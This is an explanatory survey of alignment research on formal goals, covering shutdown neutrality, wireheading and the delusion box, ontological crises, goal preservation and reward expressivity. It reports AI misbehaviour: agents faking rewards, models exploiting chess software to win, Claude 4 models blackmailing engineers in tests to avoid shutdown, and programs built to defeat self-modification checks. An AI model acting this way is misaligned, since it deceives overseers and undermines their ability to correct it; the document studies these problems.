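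Thorstad's other objection is that some remedies make agents much less useful. In one example, a game ends after two steps, which gives an agent time to collect one nearby coin. The agent can instead press a button that adds three steps and lets it collect two coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but an agent trained to be neutral about the game's length chooses at random between the shorter and longer games, and would do so even if the longer one offered a thousand coins.

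Thorstad compares this agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer for not paying. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax-dodger is making a mistake because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A neutral agent doesn't similarly prefer the longer life, so it is not making a mistake by its own standards.

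This reply defends the agent's reasoning, but the agent's users may still lose out, because they may want all the coins. Their loss is probably small when people decide how long the agent runs, because they can leave it on. It could be large when the agent has to act to keep itself running. For instance, if running out of power counts as shutdown, a neutral robot has no reason to go out of its way to recharge its battery.

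But the objection applies only to this remedy. Under Hudson's assumptions, a transformed goal loses nothing until people request an update, and in the coin example it would still favour the longer game.

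## Does the goal stay about the right things as the agent learns and changes itself?

An agent can accept every correction and still pursue the wrong thing if its goal refers to something other than what its designers intended. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on whenever its sensor reads below 20. If a lamp warms the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold. People want a warm room, which is a state of the world, but the thermostat responds only to its sensor reading, which is an input.

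A thermostat can't move the lamp itself, but a more capable agent could. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an agent whose designers want it to put an apricot on a plate. The agent watches the room through a camera, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. The agent could make cheap fake apricots that fool the person, take control of the button, or change what it receives when someone presses the button.

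*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the difference in a short formula:

r = d(u(s))

Here s is the state of the world, u(s) is its true utility, r is the reward the agent observes, and d is the function describing any change the agent has made to the signal before it arrives. Normally d leaves the signal unchanged, but once the floor-cleaning robot has taped over its sensor, d returns 1 for every state. A goal defined on inputs uses r as the score, while a goal defined on the world uses u(s).

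The two goals agree during training if the agent can't yet interfere with the signal, so good behaviour then doesn't reveal which goal the agent has learned. Arbital suggests gradually giving the agent new ways to fake its reward. At first an extra signal would flag each fake, and later the designers would switch that signal off to see whether the agent still avoided faking. Yudkowsky suspects that this would only teach the agent not to interfere with its own reward. If somebody else tampered with the button, the agent might have no reason to keep producing apricots.

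### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this kind of interference in agents modelled on AIXI. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace any observation before it reaches the agent. They asked which of four agents would use the box.

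A reward-seeking agent observes a reward between 0 and 1, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Suppose it is 80% sure that the box exists and, if it does, expects an average reward of 0.6 per step without using it. Using the box is worth at least 0.8 per step. Not using it is worth at most 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68, where the 1 assumes that the agent always gets the full reward if there is no box. With these rewards, the agent uses the box once it is more than about 71% sure that the box exists.

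The **goal-seeking agent** gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly but only three to fake the observations, it will use the box even if it gives the box only a 1 in 100 chance of existing.

The **prediction-seeking agent** scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is hard to predict, so the agent programs the box to produce something simple, such as an endless row of zeros.

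A **knowledge-seeking** agent tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as possible. The box can only show it the output of a program the agent wrote, which teaches it nothing about the world outside, so the agent doesn't consistently use the box.

The reward-seeking agent has to falsify only its reward and can still see everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and so can no longer see the real environment. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because only a change to its code could interrupt its supply of perfect rewards.

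Ring and Orseau call these results arguments rather than proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent assumes that it already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds the condition that the box must be unable to produce truly random observations, because these would be as unpredictable as anything in the world. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI system. But the agent avoids the box only because its goal is to gain information, and it could also gain information by taking a city apart to see how it works.

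Their arguments concern what the best possible agent would do, but trained agents sometimes take such a shortcut even when it isn't the best option. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, received a signal that their needs had been met, which they could refill themselves. The experimenters capped the total reward available from this signal, and solving the task was the best policy at every setting they checked. In both tasks, the agents still ended with their needs relieved and the task unsolved. A modest penalty for each refill was enough to get them to do the task.

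*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes a badly chosen measure from wireheading, in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself. Designers can improve a bad measure, but this doesn't help against wireheading because the agent can falsify the new measure too. The paper recommends designs in which agents cannot gain control of their reward signals.

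### Defining the goal on a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tried instead to remove the agent's reason for falsifying its observations. The agent first uses its history of actions and observations to find the most probable model of its environment. It then calculates utility from the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history, q is the model, and z runs over the possible sequences of hidden states in the model. Hibbard compares this to his belief that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, though he cannot see or hear them. He cares about the dogs in his mental model, and deceiving his own eyes would not make them happier.

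In one of his two examples, a variable takes a new random value, true or false, every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the variable's next value. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, for an average of 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, it loses track of the variable and its average falls to 0.5, so the agent does not alter its observations.

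Hibbard presents these as examples, not as a general proof. The incentive not to falsify observations comes from the agent's need for new information. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with a perfect model would place no value on further observations, so it would lose nothing by falsifying them.

A more serious weakness is that the agent has to learn the model. The designers must write the goal before they know what the model will contain, so they can only give a specification, which the agent must later match to something in the model. For a goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the specification might include Smith's address, photographs and a description of good health. If nothing in the model matches, the agent either fails or keeps looking. Several things might also match. For example, a waxwork of Smith could match his photographs.

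The model may also be wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Hibbard expected designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work. This is plausible for people and buildings, but harder to rely on when the agent's picture of the world changes completely.

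### The diamond maximiser

As a test case, Yudkowsky (2015), in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given practically unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because its clear physical definition avoids the difficulty of describing human values. *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, and the utility of a history of the universe as the total time that carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four other carbon atoms.

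*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how to define optimal behaviour for AIXI-like agents with a general class of utility functions, not just reward. To make such an agent value diamonds, someone still has to write a utility function that picks them out. The article *ontology identification* explains that AIXI's theories are arbitrary computer programs that predict its next input. A program that predicts a webcam's output well probably represents diamonds somehow, but no general rule can find them inside it. A goal of seeing pictures of diamonds would be easy to write, but the agent could satisfy it by putting pictures in front of the webcam.

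Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclear physics. They allow only theories in which the world consists of atoms, each with a type number and a list of the atoms bound to it. Carbon is type 6, so the agent measures diamond by counting type-6 atoms bound to exactly four others of type 6. Then it observes the results of quantum experiments. Since all its theories must consist of atoms, the simplest one that fits is that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. The agent now tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it gives no value to ordinary diamonds because its theory treats them as simulated.

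If an agent's goal is defined in terms of atoms, and the agent adopts a theory in which atoms are not basic, the goal may have no meaning in the new theory. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Goals defined on the agent's inputs avoid this problem because the inputs stay the same whatever theory it adopts, but inputs are the wrong thing for the goal to be about.

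Today's designers are unlikely to make this particular mistake, because they know about quantum physics. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. A practical agent would probably face the problem long before it discovered new physics. It would represent an aeroplane by its wings and engines rather than its atoms, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

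The common-sense response is to redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons. Arbital's definition includes carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Only someone who already knew about neutrons could have thought to decide whether to include it. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we know which parts of a mind it has and lacks. Such questions are partly about values, so better physics alone can't settle them. The agent could ask its programmers, but it might be equally unsure what counts as a programmer in its new theory.

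### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc proposed an automatic way to carry a utility function over. Each state s in the new model corresponds to one or more states t in the old one, with probabilities φ(t | s), and its utility is the average of theirs:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, from the old model to the new one. With both maps, an agent can translate a state into the other model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back. The method searches for the pair of maps that makes these indirect predictions, and the predictions of what the agent will see, as close as possible to the direct ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

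De Blanc tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs gives the utilities in the third column below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, in which the four old places are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

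| New place | Corresponding old place | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if places further right are worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

This agrees with common sense. But de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models.

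The method also values new things only by their resemblance to old ones. Carbon-14 would probably count as carbon because it behaves so similarly, whether or not the designers would have wanted that. If the new model contained something with no counterpart in the old one, the method would still give it an average of old utilities.

### The pointers problem

Diamond at least has a definition that chemists agree on. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* deals with things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. These are latent variables in people's models of the world, which means people infer them instead of observing them directly. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, including people they will never meet. But a latent variable may not correspond to anything real. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts,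 it is unclear what an AI system should do for that person.

The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here. An AI system that uses the person's model will make poor predictions wherever that model is wrong. If the system uses a better model, that model may not contain the things the person values.

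Learning from people's ratings doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide goes almost unreported, so the person notices nothing wrong and ranks that world as highly as the others. The system learns to keep mass killings out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they would have to predict all the consequences, and some actions might make no sense in their model of the world, as genetic engineering might not to someone from a premodern society.

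*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a simple kind of translation, a linear function that recovers the features in one model from those in another. Suppose a person's model contains dirt, and the other model contains dust and stains, which together make up the dirt. A goal that subtracts 2 for each unit of dirt then becomes one that subtracts 2 for each unit of dust and each unit of stains. Such a function may not exist for a given pair of models.

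In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a condition under which an agent can be sure that its concept translates into another agent's model. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and that each agent's latent variables explain everything the two parts have in common. Translation is then guaranteed if and only if each part alone determines the concept. The condition is necessary because the other agent's latent variables might contain only a full description of one part.

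The main example is temperature. In a gas that has settled down, we can learn the temperature by measuring any small region, and once we know it, the details of one region tell us almost nothing more about a distant one. The theorem also allows for small errors. In another example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. Anyone who knows the bias can work out which it was with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

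This is encouraging for one of de Blanc's cases, in which an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature and then replaces classical physics with quantum physics in its model. Temperature should carry over to the new model, but the theorem shows only that a translation exists. The agent would still have to find out which part of the new model corresponds to temperature. Some parts of the world have no natural latent, and it is much less clear whether happiness or fairness meets the conditions than whether temperature does. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 post, criticizes this line of research for relying on too few examples worked out in detail.

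### Would an agent keep its own goal?

An agent that can change its own code could also replace its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

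- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that changing itself will not affect its later behaviour.
- A **realistic** agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how the change will affect its behaviour.

Suppose that trying to win earns an average of 0.6 per move, that playing carelessly earns 0.1, and that the discount factor is 0.9. From the next move on, the agents value their options as follows:

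| Agent | Keep the goal | Switch to a utility of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, and in the worst case it will then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal, because after the change it would stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies that are just as good by its original goal. Hibbard had proved a weaker result for agents that change themselves only when they expect a strict improvement.

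The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each modification will affect it, but a real agent would have to learn this. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic agent whose goal is to receive rewards could still reprogram the chessboard to report wins, so it needs a goal defined on the world as well.

A goal can also give an agent an incentive to replace that goal. Hudson suggests a test that looks at futures the goal scores higher if it has changed than if it has stayed the same. The test lowers each of those scores to what it would be if the goal had stayed the same. If this changes which actions are best, the goal encourages tampering. The large reward for accepting shutdown in the gridworld example fails this test.

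Preserving a goal is useful only if the goal was right to begin with. A realistic agent with a badly specified goal will resist correction, like the floor robot that locked its control panel. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers want the goal to improve as the agent learns from people, the agent will also prefer to stop learning. For example, an agent that now counts smiles would expect fewer smiles if it learned to value happiness instead, so it would try to keep its present goal. The agent also preserves its goal only as written. A diamond maximiser could perfectly protect its rule for counting type-6 atoms even after adopting a theory that contains no such atoms.

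*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that self-modification can damage an agent's ability to learn even when it improves performance. If an agent keeps enlarging the range of hypotheses it considers, a limited number of corrections may no longer be enough to teach it what people meant.

Designers could require every self-modification to pass an automatic check. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to construct programs that defeat any check that always returns a decision. Such a program runs the check on its own code, then misbehaves if the check approves it and behaves well if the check rejects it. The check therefore either approves a bad program or rejects a good one.

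A check that approves only changes it can prove to be improvements will reject some good ones but let no bad ones through. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a self-improving agent, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. But the proof uses the machine's current utility function, so if that function is wrong, the machine may prove that a harmful change is an improvement.

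## Can a real system be made to pursue the goal as written?

The Gödel machine contains its utility function as a piece of code, so its designers only have to write the function correctly. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which contain no such code. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. Developers choose an objective, such as a reward, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's behaviour scores well on it. The objective is part of the training program, and the finished network may not contain it in any form.

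Some machines use a written goal directly. A chess engine searches through possible moves for a way to win, and the rules of chess define winning exactly. But the engine has a complete model of the board. To pursue a goal about diamonds or human welfare, a program needs a model of the world in which it can identify diamonds or welfare, and the best such models are themselves trained networks.

### Outer and inner alignment

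Outer alignment is the match between what designers want and the objective they train on. Inner alignment is the match between that objective and what the trained network pursues. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced these terms in 2019 and used "inner alignment" only for networks that run their own search towards an internal goal. Many researchers now use "inner misalignment" for any gap between a network's behaviour and the behaviour that would best meet its training objective.

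*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) retells a well-known failure of outer alignment from the racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted a boat to finish the race but rewarded it for passing checkpoints. The trained agent did exactly what the objective favoured, going round in a loop and collecting the same rewards for ever.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated an inner failure with another game, CoinRun. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was at the far right end of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a network keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than its training objective.

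The reward in CoinRun was correct, but "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so more practice on those levels could not have taught the agent which goal was intended. Yudkowsky's point that many concepts can fit the same set of labelled pictures also applies to goals. Moving the coin around during training helps, but designers will think of doing this only if they have noticed the ambiguity.

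### What reward does to a network

It is tempting to assume that a network trained with reward must be trying to get reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this does not follow from how training works. The argument covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in versions that do not use a model of the environment. In the simplest such method, the training program changes a weight θ after each action by

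change in θ = α × R × ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, R is the reward that followed, and α is the step size.

Suppose the floor-cleaning robot can only sweep or wait, and a single weight θ determines its probability of sweeping, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). If θ starts at 0, the robot sweeps half the time. It sweeps once and receives a reward of 1. The derivative of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p = 0.5, so with α = 1 the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability of sweeping rises to 0.62. The reward itself appears only in the training program's calculation of the new weight.

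If the robot could also tape over its sensor but never tried it, no update would strengthen taping, even though taping would bring more reward. The network would end up with whatever tendencies led to reward in the situations it encountered.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. Such a robot would choose a taped sensor that earned reward over a clean floor that earned none. Turner claims that this sort of training will not make reward a network's main aim.

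Critics reply that the claim covers too few systems. An agent that predicts how much reward each option will bring and picks the option with the most does aim at reward, and very capable agents will probably plan in some such way. Strong training may also select for reward-seeking. In long and varied training, a network that works out what the training program will reward can succeed in situations where habits learned elsewhere fail. And a language model has usually read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen an idea the model already has. Turner has since accepted this last point and now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still does not expect ordinary training to produce one spontaneously.

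The experiments do not settle the dispute. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, trained a model on progressively worse forms of cheating and then gave it chances to rewrite its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. That supports Turner's view, though today's models are much more capable than the one tested.

Models much more often complete a task in a way nobody intended. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told the models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. A reward optimiser would do this, but so would a model whose goal was simply a recorded win. A model's written reasoning may not show which goal it has, since "to get a higher reward" can be a loose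 way of saying "to do well".

Both sides of this dispute give designers reason to doubt that they can install a formal goal by using it as the reward. If Turner is right, they will have to discover the trained network's aims by experiment. If the critics are right, the network may aim at the reward signal, which matches the formal goal only while nobody interferes with the signal.

### Why training falls short of its objective

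Maier and colleagues attack a broader belief, which they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption: that training produces a model that really does satisfy its objective. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Suppose a company trains a network to recognise insects in photographs, and we could measure error rates on every photograph it will ever receive. The best possible recogniser is wrong 1% of the time. The best network of the chosen size is wrong 2% of the time, because a limited network can't represent every pattern. That difference of 1 point is the approximation error. The network that best fits the training photographs is wrong 6% of the time on all the photographs, which gives an estimation error of 4 points. The training program stops before it finds that network and delivers one that is wrong 7% of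 the time, which adds an optimisation error of 1 point and leaves the delivered network 6 points worse than the best possible recogniser.

The optimisation error can be negative, because a network that stops training early sometimes does better on new photographs than the one that fits the old photographs best. So Maier and colleagues are not quite right to treat all three errors as zero or more. The total still can't be less than zero, and for any complicated task the total is almost certainly above zero.

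Estimation error matters most for goals, because training on a limited sample changes the objective itself. If most insects in the sample sit on leaves, a network trained to detect insects can score well by recognising leaves, and will then miss an insect on an unusual background. Networks tend to learn simple patterns, which often helps them generalise but also leads them to shortcuts like this. A powerful system can also make its own training data out of date, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like.

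Even a perfect formal goal would have this problem. Maier and colleagues argue that, combined with errors in specifying the objective, it will plausibly make things worse by the designers' own standards as optimisation continues. Because nobody can calculate beforehand where that starts, they want a principled limit on optimisation. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the size of the network.

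The first half of this argument is sound, but a shortfall above zero is not enough to establish the conclusion. A network that misses a few insects may still be a recogniser of insects, and a chess program that plays imperfectly still plays to win. The harmful case requires the thick-tailed errors that El-Mhamdi and Hoang described, and Maier and colleagues say that nobody can measure this tail for a general-purpose system. The lack of a measurement is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the tail is thick. It also leaves developers with no way to calculate where the limit should be.

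### Do trained values carry over to new situations?

We therefore need experiments to find out how far a network's aims drift from its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts with a known failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests they acted on their own with software tools.

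Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what they had learned before safety training, treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as AI characters in science fiction often do. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the tests when the AI had a name other than Claude.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several sets of examples. The tests let it pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sizes below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

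| Further training | Size | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI turns down similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because the examples closely resembled the tests and the AI behaved well in all of them. Showing the right action had much less effect than explaining it. The researchers got the better answers by instructing the model to consider things like honesty and human oversight, then removed that instruction from the examples before training.

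The last row is the best evidence that values can generalise. In those examples the person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the tests. It also led to better results on a separate, broader assessment. Most of the benefit came from a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

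In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a related test on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models trained this way still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues add that these methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

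In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those from 28 experienced human researchers. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress.

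Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives less encouraging evidence from the same company: alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Lindsey also warns that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Developers who want to know what goal a network is pursuing will then have to inspect its internal activity, which is harder than reading its written reasoning.

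These findings are compatible. Training can make a model behave well in situations far from its training examples, particularly when it includes reasons for the behaviour, but developers can't yet predict where the good behaviour will stop. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

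The evidence is weaker still for formal goals. These experiments measured whether a model avoids conduct that almost everyone would condemn, and models with many slightly different sets of values would pass. A proof that a formula leads to good outcomes applies only to an agent that pursues that formula, and none of the experiments tested whether a model pursues a goal that exactly.

### Are formal goals the wrong target?

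One response is to stop writing the goal as mathematics. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 has no formula for scoring outcomes. It replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It generally puts safety first, including not undermining appropriate human oversight, on the grounds that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a language model can learn a good deal from such a document.

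Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that strict utility maximisation would make a system less capable. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000. No computer could score them all, so an intelligent system has to ignore nearly everything and concentrate on what is relevant. Heylighen thinks people do this using many overlapping and partly inconsistent values, which language models absorb from human writing.

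On this account, a company that forced a language model to consider only paperclips would remove what directs the model's attention. The model would lose flexibility and creativity and be more likely to exploit loopholes in its measure of success. It would also face an endless list of possible obstacles to paperclip production, from rust and termites to meteorites. Heylighen concludes that such a system would almost certainly never be able to exterminate humanity.

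This argument seems too strong. Exhaustive search is impossible, but a maximiser doesn't need it. Chess engines have a single fixed goal and beat every human player because they use learned or hand-written rules of thumb to decide which moves to examine. A more general system could likewise use what it had learned about relevance to pursue a goal that people would hate. The argument shows that intelligence needs good shortcuts, but it doesn't show that those shortcuts must reflect our values.

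Heylighen also expects language models to give ethical answers by default, since most published writing condemns things like murder and theft. But human writing also includes stories about ruthless machines, and Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail partly to those stories.

A defender of formal goals has a different objection, that nobody can check what would happen if a system fully pursued a prose document. Orthogonal's case for formal goals depends on asking what an unlimited calculator would do with them. The same question about Claude's constitution has no definite answer, because the text does not score outcomes and somebody has to interpret it. For example, it is unclear whether an AI that persuades its overseers to relax a rule has undermined appropriate oversight. Developers can test how a trained model handles such cases today, but a much more powerful system might interpret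 the words differently, and developers could not calculate that in advance.

A mathematical goal lets people calculate what maximising it would lead to, which is a real but limited advantage. Nobody intends Claude to pursue its constitution to the extreme, so this calculation matters less if training produces a system that does not maximise anything. Checking a formula also does not show how a network will behave if it learned something else.

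A designer could also put the formula in a capable model's instructions and tell the model to pursue it. Hudson did much the same in the coding experiment, with some success. But this approach leaves the model to work out what the symbols refer to and how seriously to take them, so the designer again depends on the model's interpretation, which the mathematics was supposed to avoid.

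## How well does reward maximisation meet the criteria?

Engineers have more experience with reward maximisation than with any other formal goal, because reinforcement learning uses reward as its training objective. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number that an agent receives over time. In 2021 David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues went further in *Reward is enough*, suggesting that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise crockery, control its arms and persuade children to make less mess.

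Three separate claims about reward are easy to confuse: that it can express any goal, that maximising it produces intelligence, and that it is a safe goal for a powerful agent. The kitchen robot example supports the second claim, because persuading children takes social intelligence. But a more capable robot might lock them out of the kitchen instead, which casts doubt on the third.

### Can reward express any goal?

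*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend only on what is happening now. It considers tasks in which some policies are acceptable and the rest are not. A reward expresses such a task if all acceptable policies earn the same expected total and every other policy earns less.

Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a hall and a kitchen, and can mop or vacuum in each. Its owners want it to mop one room and vacuum the other, and don't mind which. Let the rewards be *a* for mopping the hall, *b* for vacuuming the hall, *c* for mopping the kitchen and *d* for vacuuming the kitchen.

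| Hall | Kitchen | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop | Vacuum | Yes | a + d |
| Vacuum | Mop | Yes | b + c |
| Mop | Mop | No | a + c |
| Vacuum | Vacuum | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies earn a + b + c + d between them, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for the highest reward, the unacceptable ones must tie with them, so no choice of the four numbers can express what the owners want.

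The problem disappears if the robot's state includes a record of which tool it used last, because the designers can then reward it for switching tools. But they have to notice that they need this record. Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in very small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, they found some tasks that no reward could express. The proportion of such tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike.

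Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment. This matters for a goal fixed in advance, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals this kind of reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

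1. **Completeness**, which Thornley's second theorem also assumes.
2. **Transitivity**, which Thornley's first theorem also assumes.
3. **Independence:** if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
4. **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that experience.

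The value of an experience t followed by a history h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The cleaning task violates the fifth axiom. The robot should vacuum the kitchen if it mopped the hall, and mop the kitchen if it vacuumed the hall, so the preference between mopping and vacuuming the kitchen reverses depending on what the robot did first. Multiplying by γ can shrink or remove a preference, but cannot reverse it.

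The first four axioms are the classical conditions for having a utility function. Bowling and colleagues point out that any goal that meets them can be expressed as a reward if the reward can depend on the whole history, because the reward at each step can be the change in utility. But computing that reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

Goals that include a limit can also violate independence, and more memory doesn't help. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give the example of an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk within a limit. Suppose foraging brings 10 units of food and a 20% risk of death, hiding brings no food and no risk, and the limit is a 10% risk. The animal's best policy is to toss a coin and forage on heads, which yields 5 units on average. But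 the expected reward of tossing the coin is the average of the rewards for foraging and hiding, so the coin toss can only be the best policy if foraging every time is equally good, even though that exceeds the risk limit.

Designers often want limits like this, such as a limit on how often a taxi may brake sharply. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies using several separate rewards, which can express strictly more tasks than a single reward. In the cleaning example, one reward could count mopped rooms and the other vacuumed rooms, each with a minimum of one.

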